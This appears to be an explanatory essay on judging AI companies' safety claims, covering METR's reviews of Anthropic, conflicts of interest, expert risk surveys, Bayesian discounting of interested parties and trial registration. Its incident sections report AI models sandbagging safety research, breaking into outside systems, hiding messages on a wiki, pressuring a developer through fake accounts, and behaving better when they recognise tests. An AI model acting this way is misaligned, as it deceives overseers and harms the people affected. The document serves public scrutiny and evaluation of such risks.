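METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI companies' systems, reviewed this argument two months later. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the low rating as their best guess. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

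The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". That version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The difference is small because it concerns one safeguard and not the overall rating, and a company may have good reasons to keep weaknesses in its monitoring secret. Still, anyone who read only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much.

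The reason a risk is low affects how long it will stay low. In this made-up example, two reviewers each multiply three probabilities and reach the same answer for a present model. The last column shows their answers for a later model that is certainly able to cause a catastrophe, if nothing else changes.

| Why the reviewer thinks the risk is low | Model is misaligned | It is able to cause a catastrophe | Safeguards fail | Risk now | Risk from the later model |
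|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good alignment training | 1% | 20% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Limited ability | 20% | 1% | 50% | 0.1% | 10% |

METR's reasoning is closer to the second row. Another METR publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported in November that the abilities models need for AI research were also getting harder to measure. A low risk estimate that depends on models' limited abilities could therefore go out of date before anyone notices.

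### The same conclusion on weaker evidence

METR's other reviews of Anthropic have been similar. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted that the risk of sabotage by two earlier models was very low but disagreed with parts of Anthropic's reasoning.

The next review concerned the danger that AI will take over research and development and speed it up faster than people can manage. In February 2026, Anthropic had put the risk of a catastrophe from this at "very low", partly because of a survey about how its staff used the model. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". From Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence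 of any public report that the model had automated an important field.

By the fall METR had much better access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The disagreement matters because a threshold only works as a warning if the company recognizes when its models have crossed it.

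Outsiders can't easily judge who was right. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. It said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to interpret it.

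In all four reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating but found fault with the reasoning or evidence. If Anthropic were hiding a much higher internal estimate for its present models, METR's reviewers would have been more likely than most people to find it. What they found looks more like overconfidence in its arguments than concealment. But METR and Anthropic could both call a risk "low" while assigning it quite different probabilities, and four reviews of one company are weak evidence about the others.

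### Who pays METR and who lets it in

METR is funded by donations, and AI companies give it free access to their models. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that it had never accepted payment from frontier developers for running evaluations. It did take donations from some of their employees, though not from senior decision-makers, and those donations made up less than half of its funding.

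METR also needs the companies' permission to see anything confidential, and the terms have varied. In the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each shared their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they monitored them. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. It had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR then approved the final text.

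For the October review of misalignment, Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. It did neither, and METR says Anthropic's comments led to only minor changes. The company then gave up its veto for future work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it would give a METR team roughly the same access as its own employees. Anthropic can still remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

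Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges points out that METR has about 35 employees, some of whom have close friends at AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of the companies' staff. Financial auditors with comparable personal ties would have to withdraw. METR also gets free access to AI models, worth millions of dollars, and received $10 million from a program that Coefficient Giving had funded. Coefficient's main donors have invested in Anthropic.

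These conflicts of interest are real, but they don't all bias METR the same way. Friendships and a wish to be invited back would make it more lenient. Its donors, however, tend to worry about AI, and an organization that assesses danger benefits when people believe the danger exists. METR's published criticisms also suggest that it isn't simply protecting Anthropic. Gyges is more persuasive about power, because Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't send its government inspectors away.

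Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face, wants readers to depend less on the evaluators' judgment. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify, and that investigators should publish as much raw evidence as possible so that other scientists can form their own opinions. A catastrophe would harm those scientists too, but they have much less to gain from building AI faster. By this standard, METR's heavily redacted report in November was a disappointment, even if METR's judgment was sound.

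### Bad news the companies published themselves

AI companies disclosed many problems with their own models in 2026. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short in alignment tests. In November the company reported that an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, had covertly done worse work when a task was presented as safety research. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists problems that Anthropic admitted in August, including a production training run that trained directly on misaligned behavior and a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources.

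Cigarette companies kept their worst findings in their files, whereas these disclosures show that AI companies will publish at least some damaging results against their own interest. Readers can't tell from the disclosures how much the companies left out or failed to find.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and announced in July that it had found three cases in which its models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. In August, while collecting data for METR, it found a set of transcripts it had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The larger search makes the final count more believable, but the company might not have done it without an outsider's request for data.

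A company can also delay bad news. Moody (2026) writes in Techdirt that OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages, and that OpenAI seems to have known this for months before anyone announced it.

Even when a company reports an incident promptly, it can choose the most comfortable explanation. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its models' break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", meaning that a testing partner had accidentally connected the models to the internet. The company later backed away from this letter, according to a list of complaints reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In his reply, also reprinted there, Dario Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached real systems, but a well-behaved model might still have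 stopped when it saw that the systems were real.

Outside reviewers sometimes explain similar evidence differently than AI companies do. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they realized they were being tested. If training was the reason, the danger has gone down, but if the models only recognized the test, their good behavior is weak evidence of what they would do elsewhere.

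An outside investigation can also help explain an incident without making it less serious. Cotra and two other outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI analyzing about 1,300 transcripts from the attack on Hugging Face, and METR published their findings. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), the researchers concluded that the agents were trying to find out about a check on their answers that OpenAI never ran. OpenAI had acknowledged that its monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running them during the tests.

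Independent researchers are not always more alarmed than the companies. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) examined the same events and took a position between cybersecurity specialists and the AI safety community, many of whose members saw a crisis for alignment. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, gave more dramatic warnings that autumn than they did.

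### Surveys of the long-run risk

If AI companies' interests lead their staff to give low estimates of risk, those staff should give lower figures in surveys than similar experts elsewhere. Testing this would require a representative survey that separately reports how likely employees of frontier developers think human extinction is, and nobody seems to have published one.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest published survey, run by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. The group invited about 20,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and 2,778 answered in 2023, a response rate of about 15%. The survey used four versions of the question.

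| What the question asked about | Median answer |
|---|---|
| AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% |
| The same outcome within 100 years | 5% |
| The same outcome because people cannot control advanced AI | 10% |
| Human-level AI having an extremely bad long-run effect, such as extinction | 5% |

According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, everyone who completed the survey answered two of these versions. The 10% median looks odd because losing control of AI is only one of the ways it could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of those ways combined. Different people answered each version, which could explain some of the gap, but many respondents were probably also making rough guesses that changed with the wording.

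The medians combine academics with people in industry, and the low response rate may also skew them. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, who declined to take part because he thought many questions took the "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If others declined for the same reason, the respondents were more worried than the field as a whole.

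The size of this error depends on how much more or less likely worried researchers were to respond than others. Response rates differed by a factor of about 1.5 between some groups, such as academics and people in industry. If 40% of respondents are worried, and worried researchers were 1.5 times as likely to respond as others, the true share is still about 31%. If the others were 1.5 times as likely to respond, it is 50%.

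Other surveys separate academics from industry but measure slightly different things. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only about 3% of the researchers surveyed raised existential risk as a concern, and that the share was similar in universities and companies. The low figure doesn't contradict the AI Impacts result, because a researcher who thinks extinction has a 5% chance might still name misinformation as the bigger worry.

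Where people work seems to matter a little more when the question affects companies' costs. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 25% of people in the AI industry thought companies should be allowed to train on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics who studied AI sided with the public. The difference is small, but it fits companies' interests.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people, grouped into safety researchers, academics and industry professionals. To count as experts, they needed either graduate coursework in machine learning or one year of professional experience. Those who were least worried also tended to know the least about basic AI safety ideas. Their lack of knowledge might explain their lack of concern, but people who find a danger far-fetched also have little reason to read about it. The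 sample is too small to divide by individual employer.

Trained forecasters are a useful comparison because few of them have a career in AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%. But the superforecasters did worse than the experts on a question about AI progress that has since been settled. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the experts gave it 8.6%, and AI achieved it that year. This is a reason not to treat the superforecasters as a neutral standard, even if they have little at stake, though one question can't show which group is right about extinction.

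The institute also runs an expert panel that repeatedly answers new questions. In early results published in 2025, the institute reported no systematic differences between the answers of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists. The questions were mainly about how fast AI would progress and spread, so the answers are only indirect evidence about extinction risk.

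These surveys give little support to the idea that people working in industry give much lower estimates of the risk. The heads of Anthropic and some other developers have publicly given higher figures than the typical academic respondent, but executives who volunteer a number are not a random sample. DW11 (2026) noted in *DW11's Shortform* that the signatories of the July 2026 letter about slowing automated AI development included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Their signatures show that some senior staff are worried too, but petitions are also a self-selected sample, because they omit colleagues who read them and disagreed.

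### People choose their employers

Even a clear difference in risk estimates between employers would not prove that pay had changed anyone's mind. If half of 1,000 researchers put the risk of extinction at 20% and half at 1%, and they chose jobs partly according to these beliefs, average estimates could differ between employers without any researcher's estimate changing.

| Employer | Researchers who say 20% | Researchers who say 1% | Average estimate |
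|---|---|---|---|
| Safety nonprofits | 100 | 5 | 19% |
| Universities | 350 | 345 | 11% |
| AI developers | 50 | 150 | 6% |

A survey would find that nonprofit staff gave risk estimates three times as high as those of AI developers' staff. Critics would be wrong to blame the gap on the developers' salaries and shares or on the nonprofits' donors.

People's choice of employer can also hide the effect of pay on their estimates. Suppose one developer hires only people who put the risk at 20%, and years of good salaries and pleasant colleagues lower their estimate to 15%. They would still seem more worried than the average academic, even though their jobs had made them less worried. This could be true of Anthropic, since many of its early employees were afraid of AI before they joined. A high estimate from its staff therefore doesn't rule out that their jobs have biased them toward a lower one.

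Researchers could better test this by questioning the same people before and after they change jobs. Even then, a change of mind may have led to the move, as it apparently did for some of those who resigned from AI companies in 2026. Researchers could learn more by tracking applicants for the same position and comparing those who narrowly got it with those who narrowly missed it. The two groups should start with similar beliefs, so a later difference would be much stronger evidence that the job changed people's views.

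## How far should an interested party's estimate move our own?

People usually have to judge a company's claim that its product is safe without knowing how the company's staff formed their opinions. They can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, without first settling whether the company is lying. They have to guess how likely the company would be to make this claim if the hazard were real, and how likely if it were not. The first figure divided by the second is the likelihood ratio.

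### A reassurance that would come either way

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that a product is hazardous. Its maker would reassure the public 90% of the time if the product is hazardous and 95% of the time if it is not. Of 1,000 such products, 300 would be hazardous, and the public would hear reassurances about 270 of those and 665 of the harmless ones. Of these 935 products, 29% are hazardous, so the reassurance should lower the listener's estimate by only one percentage point.

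The likelihood ratio here is 0.90 divided by 0.95, or about 0.95. A ratio of exactly 1 would leave the estimate at 30%, so the reassurance should barely change it. Reassurance is a sign of danger only if companies offer it more often for hazardous products than for harmless ones. That can happen, because companies rarely deny dangers that nobody suspects. If makers of harmless products offered reassurance only 60% of the time, hearing it would raise the estimate to 39%. But companies usually offer reassurance after somebody has accused them, and a listener who has already taken the accusation into account shouldn't count it again when the company responds.

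The same calculation works for other statements. Each row of this table starts from 30%.

| Statement | Probability if the hazard is real | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm reassures the public | 90% | 95% | 0.95 | 29% |
| The firm admits danger but might profit from hype | 10% | 5% | 2 | 46% |
| The firm admits danger and has no motive for hype | 10% | 0.5% | 20 | 90% |
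| A campaign group warns the public | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 31% |
| The campaign group withdraws its warning | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 18% |

A warning from a campaign group that would warn people in almost any case is almost uninformative. Someone who hears both the firm's reassurance and the group's warning ends up back at 30%, because the two ratios cancel. A retraction by the group is much more informative. If the group would withdraw only 0.5% of its warnings about real hazards, a retraction would lower the estimate to 2%.

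Hearing the same thing from many interested parties is weaker evidence than it seems. Ten firms that each reassured the public independently would lower the estimate from 30% to 20%. If all ten hired the same public relations firm, their reassurances would count as roughly one. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A large number of such followers adds nothing to the guru's credibility. This applies to campaigners who get their estimates from one another as much as to executives.

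### Admissions that cost something

The admission of danger in the table should move our estimate by either 16 or 60 percentage points, depending on how often a firm with a safe product would make it. People who think fear sells AI and people who think it invites a ban can therefore reasonably react very differently to the same warning from Dario Amodei. The existential risk warning in Anthropic's IPO filing has a likelihood ratio close to 1, since the company's lawyers would probably have included it anyway.

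American courts use similar reasoning about statements against interest. They normally exclude secondhand reports of what an absent person said, but they make an exception if the statement was so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. The exception concerns only whether the speaker was sincere.

The 90% figure assumes that firms rarely mistake a safe product for a dangerous one. That was reasonable for a cigarette company with its own laboratory, but it is much less reasonable for extinction caused by AI systems that nobody has built yet. Suppose a completely honest insider would become alarmed 60% of the time if the danger were real and 30% of the time if it were not. The insider's warning would be twice as likely if the danger were real, so it should raise the estimate to 46%, no more than an admission from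 a firm that might be engaging in hype would. Evan Hubinger's warning about Anthropic's future models is good evidence of what he believes, but how far it should move anyone else's estimate depends on how well an alignment researcher can foresee such dangers.

### What is left after discounting both sides

Listeners often have to weigh two numerical estimates rather than a warning and a reassurance. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, discuss the risk for eight weeks. Afterward the typical worried participant gave a 20% chance that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100, and the typical skeptic gave 0.12%. Neither group had changed its estimates much, though each could summarize the other's arguments well.

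With the skeptics' figure rounded to 0.1%, a listener could take the ordinary average of the two estimates, which is about 10%. The geometric mean, which is the square root of their product, is 1.4%, or 14 times the low estimate and one-fourteenth of the high one. A listener who distrusts one side can also give its estimate less weight.

| Advocates' share of the weight | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
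|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 12% |
| 50% | 10% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 2% | 0.17% |

Cutting the advocates' weight from one-half to one-tenth divides the ordinary average by about five. Keeping equal weights but switching to the geometric mean divides it by seven. The choice of averaging method therefore matters at least as much as judgments about whose motives are worse, and deserves as much thought.

Discounting both sides equally has no effect on either average unless the listener has another estimate to rely on, because only relative weights matter. Suppose the listener's own estimate is 5%, and it gets half the weight while each side gets a quarter. The ordinary average is 7.5%. If the listener decides that both sides are badly biased and gives them a tenth each, it falls to 6%. Distrusting other people's estimates therefore makes the listener's conclusion depend more on the estimate they started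 with.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* recommends the ordinary average. If one of two experts has taken everything into account and the other adds nothing, but you can't tell which is which, the average is the right answer. The geometric mean is more sensitive to very small numbers. Suppose one surveyor says a house has a 50% chance of collapsing tonight and another says one in a trillion. The geometric mean is less than one in a million, which would make the house seem safe to sleep in, but few people would want to sleep there. A reader of the post offered a counterexample in which nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth puts it at one in 10. The ordinary average is about one in 100, which would make a cheap ticket an excellent investment.

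Some evidence supports the geometric method. In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues compared ways of combining forecasts from about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. A version of the method that uses odds instead of probabilities predicted better than the ordinary average, and it would give 1.6% here. But those forecasters had little reason to bias their answers and soon found out whether they were right, unlike people who make public estimates of extinction risk.

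Interested parties can manipulate both methods, though advocates can move the ordinary average more easily and skeptics the geometric mean. If advocates double their figure from 20% to 40%, the ordinary average rises from 10% to 20%, while the geometric mean rises only from 1.4% to 2%. If skeptics cut theirs from 0.1% to 0.001%, the ordinary average barely changes, but the geometric mean falls to 0.14%. Jensen Huang's 0% was about 2030, but a 0% for the whole century would reduce the geometric mean to zero whatever the other estimates were. The ordinary average seems the better default for deciding what to do, since expected losses rise in proportion to the probability, but anyone willing to say 99% can inflate it.

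Even the lowest figure in the table, 0.17%, is about one in 600, which is far larger than the tiny probabilities in Pascal's mugging. An American's chance of dying in a road accident in a given year is roughly one in 8,500, and people wear seat belts to reduce it. Many of the skeptics in the 2023 project considered their own estimates worryingly high, and one wrote that a 1% risk was high.

### Arguments and data that anyone can check

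A listener who can't see the evidence uses an expert's opinion as a sign of what the evidence is. Money weakens that connection because the expert might hold the same opinion whatever the evidence. If the listener can follow the whole argument and check every fact in it, the expert's opinion is no longer needed as a sign:

P(hazard | argument and speaker) = P(hazard | argument)

Cornfield's inequality about smoking and genes would be just as valid if a cigarette company had paid for it.

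Goldman divides an expert's statements into *exoteric* ones, which an outsider can check, and *esoteric* ones, which only specialists can. He thinks much of a typical expert argument is esoteric. An outsider can still learn something from watching experts debate. If one answers every objection and the other never does, that is some evidence that the first knows more, though a good debater or a well-coached witness can also create this impression. Elizabeth Anderson is more optimistic in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2012). She thinks ordinary citizens can judge whether the trustworthy experts agree, and one of the warning signs she suggests is an expert who keeps repeating a claim without answering objections. Critics doubt that most people have the time or training to do this well.

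Interested parties also choose which facts to present, so accurate data can mislead. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied a decision maker who depends on such parties for verifiable information. Competition between the parties is generally not enough to protect a naive decision maker, while a sophisticated and well-informed one may not need it. The sophisticated decision maker assumes the worst about anything a party could easily show but doesn't. A company with good test results will then publish them, a company with fairly good ones will publish to avoid being mistaken for a company with bad ones, and only the worst results will stay hidden.

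This approach fails when a company has an innocent reason to withhold evidence. Anthropic said it redacted METR's evidence because the material could help other developers move faster. That may be true, so readers can't assume the missing evidence was alarming.

Distrust can also improve the evidence people receive. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) models a sponsor who commissions a study to persuade an audience and has some chance of influencing the report. Raising that chance can benefit the audience, because a distrusted sponsor may have to commission a more informative study to persuade anyone. The audience would lose this benefit if it believed every sponsor or ignored all sponsored research.

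### Can anyone be accused of bias?

Almost everyone with an opinion about AI has something at stake, if only a reputation for having been right. Disqualifying anyone paid by an AI company from judging the risk would exclude most of the people who know how the largest models work, and disqualifying anyone funded by a safety donor would exclude many of those who study how the models might fail. We may be left with people who know less but happen to agree with us. Someone could use the same reasoning to dismiss all economists as servants of capitalism.

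The philosopher Alexander Guerrero calls people with both knowledge and a distinctive set of preferences *interested experts*. In *The Interested Expert Problem and the Epistemology of Juries*, Guerrero (2021) asks whether lawyers should be able to keep them off juries, and thinks the present American system handles them badly. In an earlier chapter, *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero asks what to do if all the experts may be biased, or if we can't tell which ones are, and suggests this is our usual situation.

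*Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne 2015) reviews psychological research that gives us good reasons to distrust our own accusations of bias. In one experiment, American and Canadian students who opposed the U.S. president's decision to invade Iraq saw him as more self-interested than students who supported it did. People judge others' bias by their behavior but look for their own by introspection, which rarely detects it. Telling people what others were thinking and feeling doesn't eliminate this difference. Learning about bias can even make matters worse because it gives people more ways to dismiss any argument they dislike, as *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* points out.

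Ballantyne compares the problem with flying a small plane at high altitude. A pilot short of oxygen may feel perfectly clear-headed while getting the fuel calculation wrong, so the pilot needs an oxygen detector to know whether to trust the answer. Ballantyne concludes that in most serious disagreements we have no such instrument for bias and should be less confident than we are. He does think some charges of bias are justified. At a school music contest, for example, you can reasonably discount a father's opinion that his son played best, unless you learn that he is a professional judge trained to avoid favoritism.

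This objection is serious for anyone who uses bias to dismiss an opponent, but adversarial discounting is much more limited. However strong the speaker's motive, distrust normally moves the likelihood ratio of their assurance only as far as 1, at which point it should not change our estimate. An AI engineer whose assurance we ignore can still show us how a model works.

The size of the discount should also depend on how wrong people in that position have been. The funding effect Cochrane measured in drug trials is a reason for some caution about sponsored trials, but rejecting them all would waste a lot of sound research.

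A listener can also look for explanations other than bias. *Why They Disagree* examines arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast by separating people's definitions, factual claims, causal beliefs and moral premises. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project found that the skeptics tended to assume the world changes slowly, while the worried group gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. Part of the gap also depended on the period and kind of harm being considered. When the question covered the next thousand years and included a collapse in population or well-being, the skeptics' typical answer was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. Motives may have influenced which assumptions each person found natural, but a gap of this kind can arise without dishonesty.

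People can still guess low ratios for their opponents and high ones for their friends. It helps to choose the grounds for a discount before knowing whom they will hurt, and to use grounds that other people can check.

### When one side deserves a larger discount

How far a reassurance should move our estimate depends partly on how much the speaker could lose by admitting the hazard. The firm in the table reassured the public 90% of the time about a real hazard because admitting it would have been ruinous. A firm that could drop the product at little cost might give the same reassurance only 50% of the time, and its reassurance would then lower the estimate from 30% to 18%. Losses that the speaker would suffer whatever it said don't matter here.

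An interested party that controls the evidence can more easily maintain a false statement, because nobody else can test it. Robert Kehoe had this advantage with leaded gasoline, but the cigarette companies did not. Campaigners rarely have exclusive evidence, although they can choose which studies to mention. Nobody yet has decisive evidence about superintelligence, so both sides rely heavily on judgment, and a listener has little to check their claims against.

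The penalty for being caught lying can make even a greedy company believable. Suppose the firm in the table would go bankrupt if a court found that it had lied, so when a hazard is real, it reassures the public only 30% of the time. Its motive hasn't changed, but its reassurance now lowers our estimate that the hazard is real from 30% to 12%. A penalty works only if somebody can discover the lie in time. Cigarette executives denied the danger for about half a century before Judge Kessler's ruling. Advocates similarly risk embarrassment if they predict a catastrophe by a certain date and it doesn't happen, but they risk much less if they give no date.

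An interested party's belief also deserves more weight if it came before the stake, as Amodei's fear of superintelligence did. Kehoe developed his theory that lead was harmless after General Motors hired him. A doctor who had published the same theory years earlier would have deserved more trust.

A long-held belief is weaker evidence if somebody chose the speaker because of it. Ballantyne gives the example of a lawyer who searches for experts favorable to her side. Each witness may be honest and have held the same opinion for years, but the jury still hears a biased sample. Companies also hire and fund people this way, as do foundations worried about AI. In these cases, a listener should trust each expert more than the impression that many experts agree.

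These considerations can conflict. A founder may have feared a technology for years before acquiring a billion-dollar stake in it, and there is no formula for weighing one fact against the other. But people who disagree about the technology can at least check when the founder first expressed the fear, what the stake is worth and what outsiders are allowed to inspect.

### How medicine stopped guessing about motives

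Medical journals faced a similar problem with drug companies. They could ask researchers to declare who had paid them, but readers still had to guess how much to discount the results, and they learned nothing about unpublished trials. In June 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline, accusing it of publishing only one of at least five studies of its antidepressant paroxetine in children and adolescents. The company denied wrongdoing and settled that August, paying $2.5 million and promising to post summaries of its trials online.

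The following month, the editors of leading medical journals announced that, for trials starting from July 2005, they would consider publishing the results only if the researchers had put the trial on a public register before enrolling the first patient. The entry states what the trial is testing, how many patients it needs and which outcome will decide whether the treatment worked. A 2007 law also required companies and universities to register many trials in the United States and report their results, with fines for those that didn't.

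Registration lets readers find missing trials without knowing anyone's motive. In the earlier example of selective publication, a reader of the company's seven published papers would conclude that 14% of studies find harm. A reader who also had a register would see that three studies were missing. If that reader assumed all three had found harm, they would count four out of ten, or 40%, which was the true rate.

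In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues showed how much selective reporting could distort the published record. Companies seeking approval for a drug had to tell the U.S. Food and Drug Administration about their trials beforehand, so the agency had a record of them whether or not they were published. Turner's team used these records to trace 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. The agency had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36, three appeared as failures, 11 appeared in a form that made them look successful, and 22 never appeared. As a result, 94% of the published trials looked successful, while the agency had judged only 51% of all 74 positive.

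In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed large heart disease trials funded by the U.S. government. Of the 30 published before 2000, when the main American trial register opened, 17 showed a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published afterward. Registration might not account for the whole drop, because better standard care may have made the benefits of new treatments harder to show. But the drop suggests that researchers without a company behind them had also been choosing outcomes that favored the treatment.

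Trial reporting rules need enforcement. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues found in 2020 that researchers had reported results on time for only 41% of the American trials whose results were due, and that the government had not yet fined anyone. Companies had complied more often than universities. Registration also can't prevent a sponsor from testing a drug against a weak alternative or avoiding a trial that might go badly.

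AI developers could announce safety tests before running them and then publish every result. That would help people judge claims about present models, but it would do much less for estimates of extinction by 2100, which rest mostly on judgment about systems that don't exist yet. The nearest equivalent for those estimates is to have both sides make dated predictions about earlier events. Participants in the 2023 forecasting project looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring the two groups closer together. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down, but the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap.
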